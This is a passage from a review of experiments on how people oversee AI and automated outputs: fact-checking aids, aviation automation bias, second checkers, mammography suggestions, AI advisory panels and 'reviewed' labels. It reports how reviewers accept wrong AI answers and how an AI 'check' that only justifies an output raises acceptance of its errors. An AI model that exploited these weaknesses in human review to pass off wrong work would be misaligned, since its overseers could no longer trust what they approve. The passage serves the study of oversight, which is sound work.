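However, participants who saw both arguments gave less accurate probabilities for the final answers, with a Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.376 compared with 0.329. Their better accuracy on the model's errors also comes from an exploratory comparison, not a planned test. Reading two opposing arguments seems to make people less sure of the AI without reliably helping them recognize when to doubt it.

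In the second study, participants received long answers written by GPT-4 and researched them online. One group also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims, which did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. People who have read a false answer know what to search for, and they often find some support for it. If this is typical, a reviewer's statement that he looked into a claim is less reassuring than it seems.

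An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues had more encouraging results. People who chatted with a model answered hard questions more accurately than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, though this may be because harder questions led to longer chats. They suggest that participants did well partly because they answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. If this strategy explains much of the gain, the gain will shrink as models become able to answer whatever their reviewers can.

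### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind provide the most detailed comparison of different kinds of help. They asked people to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from real replies by Gemini, Google's chatbot, was accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with it.

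The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People hired through the research platform Prolific were right on 75.1% when they worked alone, and a majority vote among them was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, and the majority vote did better. Leaving only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

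Jain and colleagues then tested whether AI help would make people even better on these low-confidence sentences. They ran ten conditions, with about 72 participants in each. One group had no help. The second saw the search results, and the third also saw the selected quotations. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two full fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts, in effect a one-round debate. All the groups that received help read warnings that the material could be misleading.

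| Help shown | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The figure of about 45% follows from the other two in its row. Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy the most when the AI was right, but lowered it by about as much when the AI was wrong. Quotations without a verdict raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also led to overreliance. A verdict alone had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

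Search results alone made little difference (68.7% overall), so the selection of quotations seems to matter. The opposing fact-checks produced the lowest overall accuracy, 64.9%, though that could be chance too. They didn't raise accuracy where the AI was right or lower it where the AI was wrong. Participants had twice as much text to read as in the next-longest condition and may have stopped paying attention. Jain and colleagues also note that in earlier studies debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't.

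The advantage of quotations is plausible, because a person who reads the source passage can check the sentence against it. A wrong verdict can also come with useful quotations, which the split by verdict doesn't show. But the overall gain (p = 0.023) was the best of nine comparisons, and a result this strong would appear fairly often by chance among that many. The gain also applies only to sentences where the AI was unsure. On sentences where it was more confident, some of the fuller kinds of help did better than quotations alone, although the AI was also more accurate by itself on those sentences.

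Jain and colleagues repeated the condition with quotations and collected more ratings for each sentence. Combining these people's majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% on the full set, compared with 89.3% for the earlier combination with unaided people. But some participants had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the gain.

The third wave of experiments makes that explanation more likely. By then, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. On the sentences where the AI had low confidence, they scored 74.1%, close to the 75.1% that people had reached with quotations in the repeat, and quotations no longer helped. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, scored 70.0% on these sentences, significantly worse than unaided raters. Practice had made the raters more accurate, so they had more accuracy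 to lose by following the AI.

### An AI check beside the answer

Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web, but Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, limited what each reviewer could see. They had an AI fill in a table of facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three articles about endangered animals. They then asked 162 people in the United States to mark each entry as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the last had an explanation by an AI. The researchers told this last group that "a different AI will check the answer".

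The published averages for accuracy and acceptance are enough to work out catch rates and false rejection rates if exactly 30% of the entries were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
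| False rejection rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Accepted entries that were correct (calculated) | 89% | 91% | 79% |
| Trust in the AI that filled in the table, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The three methods had similar accuracy, and the differences could be due to chance, but the kinds of error were very different. People caught about 40% of the wrong entries with the AI explanation, compared with 74% with the article. The entries they accepted were correct 79% of the time with the explanation and 89% with the article. If they had accepted every entry unread, 70% would have been correct.

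Signal-detection formulas give a d′ between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three groups, so their ability to tell right from wrong was about the same. The criterion c was lower with the AI explanation (about −1.15) than with the article (about −0.35), which means people were more willing to accept. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they match the pattern Cai and colleagues found in AI judges, where explanations increased acceptance with little change in discernment.

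All the groups judged entries from the same set, so trust rose without any improvement in the answers. People who saw the AI explanation didn't trust it any more than other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they did trust the AI that had filled in the table more. This suggests that a check can improve the reputation of the AI that produced the work. Irons and colleagues' explanation is that people who had just accepted most of the entries may have concluded that the AI was good at the job.

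The "check" was weak because Irons and colleagues had instructed the second AI to justify each entry, although it sometimes explained why the entry was wrong instead. Participants therefore read an argument for the entry that was labeled as a review, and they had no article to compare it with. They could do little except follow the explanation or guess, so blaming them for overreliance seems a little harsh. An AI instructed to find faults, as CriticGPT was, might have led to a much higher catch rate. The experiment is a better guide to products that show a supporting explanation and call it verification.

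The three paragraphs are the closest match to DeepMind's quotations, and they also worked well. People took less time with them than with the full article, and the catch rate was, if anything, higher. But the paragraphs also made people somewhat too suspicious, perhaps because a paragraph that doesn't mention a fact can look like evidence against it. For entries that summarised several parts of an article, accuracy was highest with the full text, although its advantage over the paragraphs could be due to chance.

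### Time, pay and practice

Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to check an argument against a passage that most adults would need well over ten minutes to read. The evaluators could compare the argument with fragments of the text at best, so their false acceptance rates of 65% and 70% apply less to reviewers with ample time than to hurried ones, such as a manager with 30 reports to approve in a morning. More time wouldn't prevent every miss, since CriticGPT caught many bugs that experienced programmers had overlooked after nearly an hour.

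AI help doesn't necessarily save time either. Every kind of help in the DeepMind study made people slower, and those who saw only search results took the longest. In the CSIRO study, however, the AI explanation nearly halved the time per judgement. This may be because DeepMind's raters had links to follow, while the CSIRO participants with the AI explanation could only read it and decide.

Hired raters have little at stake, so they may rely on the AI more than an employee whose name goes on the report would. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of higher stakes by offering some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Unaided accuracy on the low-confidence sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still overrelied on it. In Recchia and colleagues'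 study, telling people about a possible £6 bonus had no detectable effect either. Responsibility for a serious mistake may affect people differently than a small bonus does, but these results make carelessness a less likely explanation for overreliance.

The selection of raters could bias the results in the other direction. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35, dropping those with very low accuracy and especially those who agreed blindly with the model, so ordinary readers may be easier to convince than those who remained. Specialists in the subject may be harder to convince, but DeepMind's practised raters show that people skilled at a task can still be misled by a wrong verdict shown on the screen.

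The need for an answer key also affects which errors people see in these experiments. Contractors wrote CriticGPT's test bugs to be subtle. The wrong entries in the CSIRO study came from an AI instructed to write plausible but incorrect ones. Gemini wrote its false sentences without being told to, but three trained raters had to decide what was true, and Jain and colleagues dropped any sentence that even one rater thought needed no checking. That leaves out vague claims common in business reports, such as a statement that a supplier "takes compliance seriously". These experiments could not count a reviewer's approval of such a claim as an error.

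## Experiments on automation bias and on second checkers

In the CSIRO study, the people who saw only an AI explanation had nothing to compare it with. The aviation researchers who first described automation bias showed participants the correct information on the same simulator screen as the machine's advice. Many participants followed the advice even though they knew that the correct information was always right.

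### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid missed six of the 100 events in the eight flights and gave a wrong prompt at six others. The students were told beforehand that the aid could fail but the gauges and map could not.

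Students with the aid made errors of omission, missing an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of its six wrong prompts. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six and only one person followed none, although the gauge or map that contradicted the prompt was in plain view.

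The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where its prompt was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where the prompt was wrong or missing. If the students' behavior had stayed the same, they would have done better without the aid once it failed on more than about one event in five.

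The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time when it told them to do something. The true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain their errors. Errors were more common among students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map (a correlation of 0.44 with omissions and 0.66 with commissions). Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid had failed made fewer errors, perhaps because those who kept checking the gauges noticed more of its failures.

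Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots in one simulator experiment shut down an engine after a false fire message, although five other indicators contradicted it. In another set of simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected signals that had not been there. A reviewer may therefore sincerely but wrongly report having seen confirmation of a claim.

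Mosier and colleagues also tried to make pilots more careful by holding them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors. That comparison was post hoc, though, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other.

### Two people at the controls

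Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. To test whether a second person reduces automation bias, Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the screen and also worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring.

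Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If each member of a pair independently had a 31% chance of missing an event, both would miss it about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large, though it could have missed a small one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result in a journal article on two-person crews.

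The co-pilots were not ideal second checkers, because they had sums to do, saw the same display and prompts as the pilot, and had to persuade the pilot before anything happened. But many second reviewers in offices work under similar conditions, with their own tasks to finish and a draft that already contains the machine's answer.

Skitka also varied the instructions. Participants told they could verify the aid's prompts obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told they must verify every prompt obeyed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Telling people about the two errors and how to avoid them lowered the average to 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt on the screen made no difference.

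None of these measures reduced omissions. A likely reason is that a wrong prompt gives a trained person something to check, but to catch a missing prompt she has to keep watching everything. Alberdi (2009) argues that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of such errors. Organisations that use it tend to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of those causes.

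### When a second check adds detection

Adding a second checker can make the first less careful. Suppose an inspector working alone catches 70% of faulty parts. If two inspectors each catch 70% and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%. If the second relaxes because a colleague has already looked, and catches only 40%, the pair catches 82%. If the first also drops to 40% because somebody will look afterwards, the pair catches 64%, which is less than one careful inspector catches alone. The pair does worse than that inspector whenever each catches less than about 45%.

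Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing. Skitka's review of the research cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a computer screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. This task is close to pure inspection, so the result is relevant to anyone who adds another signature to a form to catch more faults. However, the review also cites research finding that people perform better on familiar tasks when others are present, so a second checker doesn't always make the first one lazier.

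How the second person checks probably matters as much as how hard she tries. In a medication check, a nurse who works out the dose from the prescription may notice that her colleague misplaced a decimal point. If she reads through his calculation instead, she starts from his answer and can easily make the same mistake.

An AI model can also act as the second checker, and people may misjudge how much it adds. In an interview published by MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, the researcher Alex Moehring says that people don't account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. Moehring proposes training AI tools to focus on information that people aren't already using. Such a tool might help people more even if it performs worse on its own.

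### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Breast screening is a good place to study these problems because two radiologists often read each mammogram, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers they missed. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

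| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was. In clinical practice, that kind of error can send a healthy woman for further tests.

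The suggestions were right for 70% of the last 40 mammograms. If the averages in the table apply to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right, so they would have done better by copying every suggestion. The very experienced ones got about 71% right, roughly the same as copying.

Diagnostic Imaging notes that no radiologist read the images without AI suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the suggestions reduced anyone's accuracy. Correct suggestions must have contributed to the 80% accuracy on the images where they appeared, so part of the gap between that figure and the 20% accuracy with wrong suggestions reflects help rather than harm. The images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to rate. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured responses to what radiologists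 believed was a new product.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that also recorded where radiologists looked. When the AI wrongly suggested that an image showed no cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39%. They were less likely to fix their eyes on the cancer, and they looked at it for less time. So in at least some of the misses, the radiologists hadn't looked closely enough to form an opinion that could conflict with the AI's.

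### A screening trial with 106,000 women

By contrast, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found that AI support improved breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports their Swedish trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and helped them spot cancers.

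Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading (p = 0.031). The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after one screening and before the next was due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign in it that radiologists missed more cancers because they relied on the AI.

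Both kinds of screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the AI-supported group didn't find more cancers merely by calling more women back. Discriminability, measured by d′ in signal-detection theory, rose from about 2.8 to about 3.0. The improvement held for invasive cancers but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Radiologists also had less to read.

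The Swedish result is compatible with the one from Dratsch and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues planted wrong suggestions and counted how often radiologists followed them. Gommers and colleagues measured how the whole arrangement performed on ordinary women, including all the cases where the AI was right.

AI support can weaken radiologists' checking and still raise the total number of cancers they find, as an invented example shows. Suppose the AI marks 85 of 100 cancers. Without AI, radiologists would find 66 of those 85 and 8 of the other 15, for a total of 74. With AI, they would find 76 of the marked cancers but only 4 of the unmarked ones, for a total of 80. Something like this may have happened in Sweden, or the radiologists there may have handled the AI's misses well. The overall detection rates are compatible with both.

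The trial also tested a particular division of work, in which the AI sorted the examinations before the radiologists read them so that a hospital could concentrate its second readings where the system predicted they would be most useful. Simply adding an AI verdict to every image could produce a different result, even with an equally accurate model.

### Reasons given with a recommendation

A mammogram reading eventually proves right or wrong, but much professional review involves judging ideas and plans. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 228 people who screened 48 proposals for improving access to health care, all submitted to MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. Of the screeners, 72 were staff, judges or others connected with MIT Solve, and 156 were students or recent graduates.

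The screeners had to pass or reject each proposal on five criteria, with a timer set to two and a half minutes. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI recommendation, a GPT-4 recommendation alone, or a GPT-4 recommendation with a written rationale. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48 proposals. Lane and colleagues had set its threshold to reject more than half, as the organisers wanted.

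The table gives the share of human decisions that matched GPT-4's, including decisions by people who never saw its recommendation. The figures in the last two rows follow from the published pass rates and differences.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Not shown | Shown alone | Shown with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
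| Reject on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Most of the increase came from the recommendation itself. The rationale had a clear additional effect only when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, where people without AI disagreed with it most. This may be because screeners can check an objective criterion against the application but have less to weigh against a confident rationale when the criterion is subjective. Expertise did not significantly change the effect of either kind of help on rejections.

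The more people clicked around the application, the more likely they were to override GPT-4's rejections on objective criteria, particularly when they could see its rationale. Closer reading may have led them to disagree, or people who already disagreed may have gone looking for support.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) also assess the quality of the decisions in a later conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They report that both groups with AI outperformed people working alone, but that rationales did not improve quality further. They also warn that rationales may have led people to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

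A newer version seems less favourable to rationales. According to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved decisions in that version, but recommendations with rationales did not. People shown rationales rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced, because they were less likely to override GPT-4 when it was wrong. An expert panel can be wrong about which ideas will succeed, so these "errors" are partly disagreements between people. Still, both versions found that rationales increased compliance without improving quality.

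This is overreliance on a harsh reviewer. Misplaced trust kept good proposals out here, whereas in most of the earlier experiments it let wrong answers through. A funding body would not normally discover the mistake, because a rejected venture rarely gets the chance to succeed.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In its experiment, adding written explanations to AI predictions somewhat increased people's reliance on the predictions but did not substantially change the accuracy of their decisions, however persuasive the explanations were. There was some early evidence that the most persuasive explanations made decisions worse.

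### Clinicians given flawed advice

Incorrect AI advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice, despite their expertise and strong reasons to get a diagnosis right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds, since a tenfold rise in probability would require people to start at 10% or below), while incorrect advice pushed accuracy well below the unaided level. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues lacked this comparison with unaided accuracy.

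The same review reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since students in Skitka's experiment followed wrong prompts they could have checked at a glance.

Expertise seems to offer some protection against persuasive explanations. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people looked at skin images with help from an AI. The physicians resisted wrong explanations better than the lay people. That fits the pattern among radiologists, although even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

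Clinicians can also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well alone. The paper's own randomised study found a sign of overreliance on an AI that listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while the physician was still questioning the patient. The timing may matter, because a physician who hears a diagnosis early can steer the remaining questions towards it, and the answers will then seem to support it.

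### Error rates in the laboratory and at work

Experimenters usually plant errors more often than a good system would make them, because rare errors take many cases to study. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, and the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. If those suggestions had been wrong only 2% of the time, each radiologist would have had to read 600 mammograms to see as many errors.

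At work, rarer errors mean less total harm, but people may miss a larger share of them. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to make the system credible, and an employee who has seen a thousand has far more reason to stop checking. But a radiologist with a real patient may look harder than one in an experiment. Catch rates in the laboratory could therefore be higher or lower than those in any given workplace.

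Overreliance is also hard to see in overall accuracy figures when the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues kept the same habits but received wrong suggestions only 5% of the time. The inexperienced ones would rate about 77% of mammograms correctly and the very experienced ones about 80%. A hospital could reasonably conclude that experience matters little when AI is available, even though its most experienced radiologists would be more than twice as likely to rate a mammogram correctly when the AI was wrong. To measure that difference, the hospital would have to look at the AI's errors separately, and it would need 2,000 mammograms with known outcomes to find 100 of them.

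## Experiments and surveys on readers who know an output was reviewed

The radiologists and proposal screeners could look at the case as well as the AI's verdict, but the purchasing committee in the supplier example only reads the finished report and hears that it passed review. Researchers can test whether such news changes what people believe by varying how many advisers agree, whether people see a second opinion, or what a label says about who checked a text. Agreement among several AIs made people much more willing to follow them, even when the AIs were wrong. But second opinions also made people doubt good advice, and merely mentioning human checking often had little effect.

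### Panels of AI advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person read 50 short profiles and answered the same yes-or-no question about each: whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. Participants gave a first answer, read predictions with short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and gave a final answer. The AIs were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of questions. Each tree was right on exactly 35 of the 50 profiles.

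People were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice. On the income task, final accuracy was 73.7% for people with three AIs and 70.6% for those with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three AIs and 64% with one. The number of AIs made no clear difference on the reoffending task, and people with five AIs were not significantly more accurate than those with one on any task.

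If advisers who are each right 70% of the time erred independently, the majority would be right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. These trees had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared errors, and a fourth and fifth tree would then add less. Tsuchiya and Baba also blame three-to-two splits, because when the panel of five divided that way, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

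Agreement within a panel mattered much more than the panel's size. For panels of three, the table shows how often participants switched to the majority's answer when their first answer had differed from it. The figures for wrong majorities are calculated from the published share of people who kept a correct answer.

| Task | Unanimous, right | Unanimous, wrong | Two to one, majority right | Two to one, majority wrong |
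|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

On the income task, people abandoned a correct answer 79% of the time when all three AIs on the panel gave the wrong one, and 40% of the time when the majority was wrong but one AI dissented. Abandoning a correct answer because of wrong advice is overreliance in the strict sense. Across the three tasks, unanimous panels were about as persuasive when they were wrong as when they were right.

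Giving weight to unanimity was still reasonable, because unanimous panels were highly accurate and people's accuracy on the reoffending and dating tasks rose after unanimous advice. But people seem to have had no good way to tell when a unanimous panel was wrong. On the income task, their confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 (on a scale from 0 to 6) after unanimous advice and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after split advice.

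The figures for wrong unanimous panels are the least certain in the table. Participants' percentages varied about as widely as percentages can, probably because many participants saw only one or two such panels. Tsuchiya and Baba also didn't assign the level of agreement, which depended on the profile. Unanimous and split panels therefore advised on different cases, which may explain some of the difference between them.

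A single dissenter helped less in panels of five. On the reoffending task, people who had disagreed with the majority switched to it 67% of the time when all five AIs agreed and 38% when one dissented. On the dating task, the rates were 65% and 42%. The drop on the income task, from 88% to 74%, could be due to chance. The dissenter did not significantly increase how often people kept a correct answer against a wrong majority on any of the three tasks. On the reoffending task, it mostly led people to reject good advice. When people had first disagreed with the panel, 67% of their final answers were right after unanimous advice and 37% after four-to-one advice.

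Tsuchiya and Baba think people followed the panels partly because of social pressure, but the evidence for this is weak. They calculated 18 correlations between switching and either how much pressure people felt or how intelligent they thought the AIs were. Three were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Giving the AIs faces, names and a chatty tone changed neither accuracy nor reliance. Most people may have just counted votes, as several said they did.

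The AIs in these panels each made their own prediction, whereas a reviewer usually starts from a finished draft. The experiment doesn't show whether readers would give less weight to a reviewer's agreement with a draft.

### Agreement that builds during a conversation

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), each of 127 participants stated an opinion and then discussed it in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. After each of four rounds, participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. The last began the same way, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

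On factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. Halfway through the conversation, they were also about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations more confident than people who faced a single opponent. When supporting agents switched sides one by one, confidence rose later, but the final gap over the single-opponent group was about as large. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even if nobody adds new facts. The effects were smaller and less consistent on questions of value, such as policy preferences.

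These agents opposed the participant and did not review an output, whereas nobody is trying to change the mind of a reader who hears that a second model approved a report. Lee and Lee attribute the effect to the pattern of agreement rather than the content of the messages, but their design can't fully separate the two. Three opponents can produce more counterarguments than one, and a person with two supporters has less reason to change their view. The main results also show how far people changed their views, but not whether they moved towards the truth.

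Agreement sometimes backfired. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, some participants suspected coordination and held to their original view more firmly. Some also dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and saw the dissenter as more independent.

### Second opinions that increase doubt

Three experiments in Lu, Wang and Yin's *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) provide the strongest evidence against a simple link between review and trust. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave its answer for each review and was right on 15. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw the judgement of another worker, who had read the review without seeing the AI's answer. Lu and colleagues chose workers who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews.

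Second opinions from workers who mostly agreed with the AI cut overreliance by 12 percentage points but raised underreliance by 6 points. Both changes were larger when the second opinions came from workers who disagreed with the AI more often.

Overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Over 20 film reviews, the second opinions led participants to reject, on average, 0.6 more of the AI's five wrong answers, but also 0.9 more of its fifteen right ones. As with the break-even rule for revision, the result depends on how accurate the AI already is. With effects of this size, second opinions would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time.

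Agreement did not increase reliance either. When the AI was right, people who saw a worker agree with it were no more likely to accept its answer than people who saw no second opinion. When the AI was wrong, the odds that they accepted its answer were 37% to 53% lower, even though the worker had made the same mistake. People may have noticed the disagreements on other film reviews and lowered their trust in the AI overall. Within the groups that saw second opinions, people followed the AI more when the worker agreed than when the worker disagreed. This analysis was exploratory, but its results conflict with the idea that a second approval automatically makes an error more convincing.

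In a second experiment, with 516 people, some participants were told that the second opinions came from another worker, and others that the same opinions came from another AI with a different algorithm. The stated source made no significant difference to reliance. The condition closest to a product with an AI reviewer, in which a supposed second AI usually agreed with the first, had the worst combination of results. Overreliance did not fall significantly, underreliance rose, and accuracy was significantly lower than with no second opinion.

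The participants can't have read the film reviews with much care. The 20 reviews were 280 to 300 words each, nearly 6,000 words in total, and most adults would need more than 20 minutes to read them. The median participant in the first experiment finished in just under three minutes. Participants could also have earned three-quarters of the maximum bonus by following the AI every time. These results are probably better evidence of how hurried people combine two verdicts than of how a second opinion affects someone who has studied the document, but they are still relevant because people do approve documents in a hurry.

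The last experiment had 336 participants in three groups, two of which could click to ask for a second opinion. Only about a third of the people with this option used it. They asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance. Among people who asked for opinions from workers who mostly agreed with the AI, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people without the option, and underreliance did not rise significantly. But only 31 people asked for these opinions, and because they chose to ask, they may have been more careful in ways that matching on age, education and similar traits doesn't capture.

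Tsuchiya and Baba's results conflict less with those of Lu and colleagues than they seem to. Tsuchiya and Baba found large effects when they compared unanimous panels with split ones, but people who initially disagreed did not switch significantly more often with a panel than with a single AI. In both sets of experiments, people became more trusting when the advisers agreed than when they disagreed, but adding advisers did not reliably increase trust.

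That difference matters when an organisation shows its readers only the approvals, because every review then looks unanimous. None of these experiments hid the disagreements from participants, so their results may understate how much readers would trust an output if they saw only approvals.

### Labels on an identical text

Readers often learn that an output was reviewed only from a short label. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested how such a label affects readers when the text stays the same. In two studies, they showed a total of 2,280 people four short exchanges in which a patient asks about colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux or giving up smoking and receives an answer. One group read that a physician had written the answers, another that an AI had, and another that a physician and an AI had produced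 them together.

People rated advice labelled "human + AI" no more reliable than advice labelled "AI", so adding a physician to the label produced no detectable gain in trust. The first study was large enough that it would very probably have detected a gain of about 0.27 standard deviations, but it could have missed a smaller one. People rated both kinds of advice as less reliable than advice labelled "human", by just under 0.3 standard deviations in the first study. In the second study, whose participants were representative of the UK population, people were also less willing to follow the advice if they believed an AI had been involved.

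The "human + AI" label was the true one. ChatGPT had drafted every answer, and a physician had edited each one and checked it for accuracy. People who rated the advice lower because of that label were discounting a review that had taken place.

The label's wording may matter. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more once they were assured that humans would keep the final decision. A label that names two authors doesn't specify which could overrule the other. Participants were also judging advice given to someone else, whereas people with a worrying symptom of their own might take more comfort from a doctor's involvement, or look for it more carefully.

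All the advice in the study by Reis and colleagues was sound, so the study can't show how the label affects people's response to errors. None of the label and second-opinion studies here put a statement such as "verified" or "reviewed by a human" on a mixture of right and wrong outputs and compared acceptance with and without it. The second experiment by Lu and colleagues comes closest, since the researchers knew which of the AI's answers were wrong, but its labels gave the source of a second opinion and did not say that the output had been reviewed. The higher trust in the CSIRO study can't be attributed to the word "check" either, because the people who saw that word had no article to consult.

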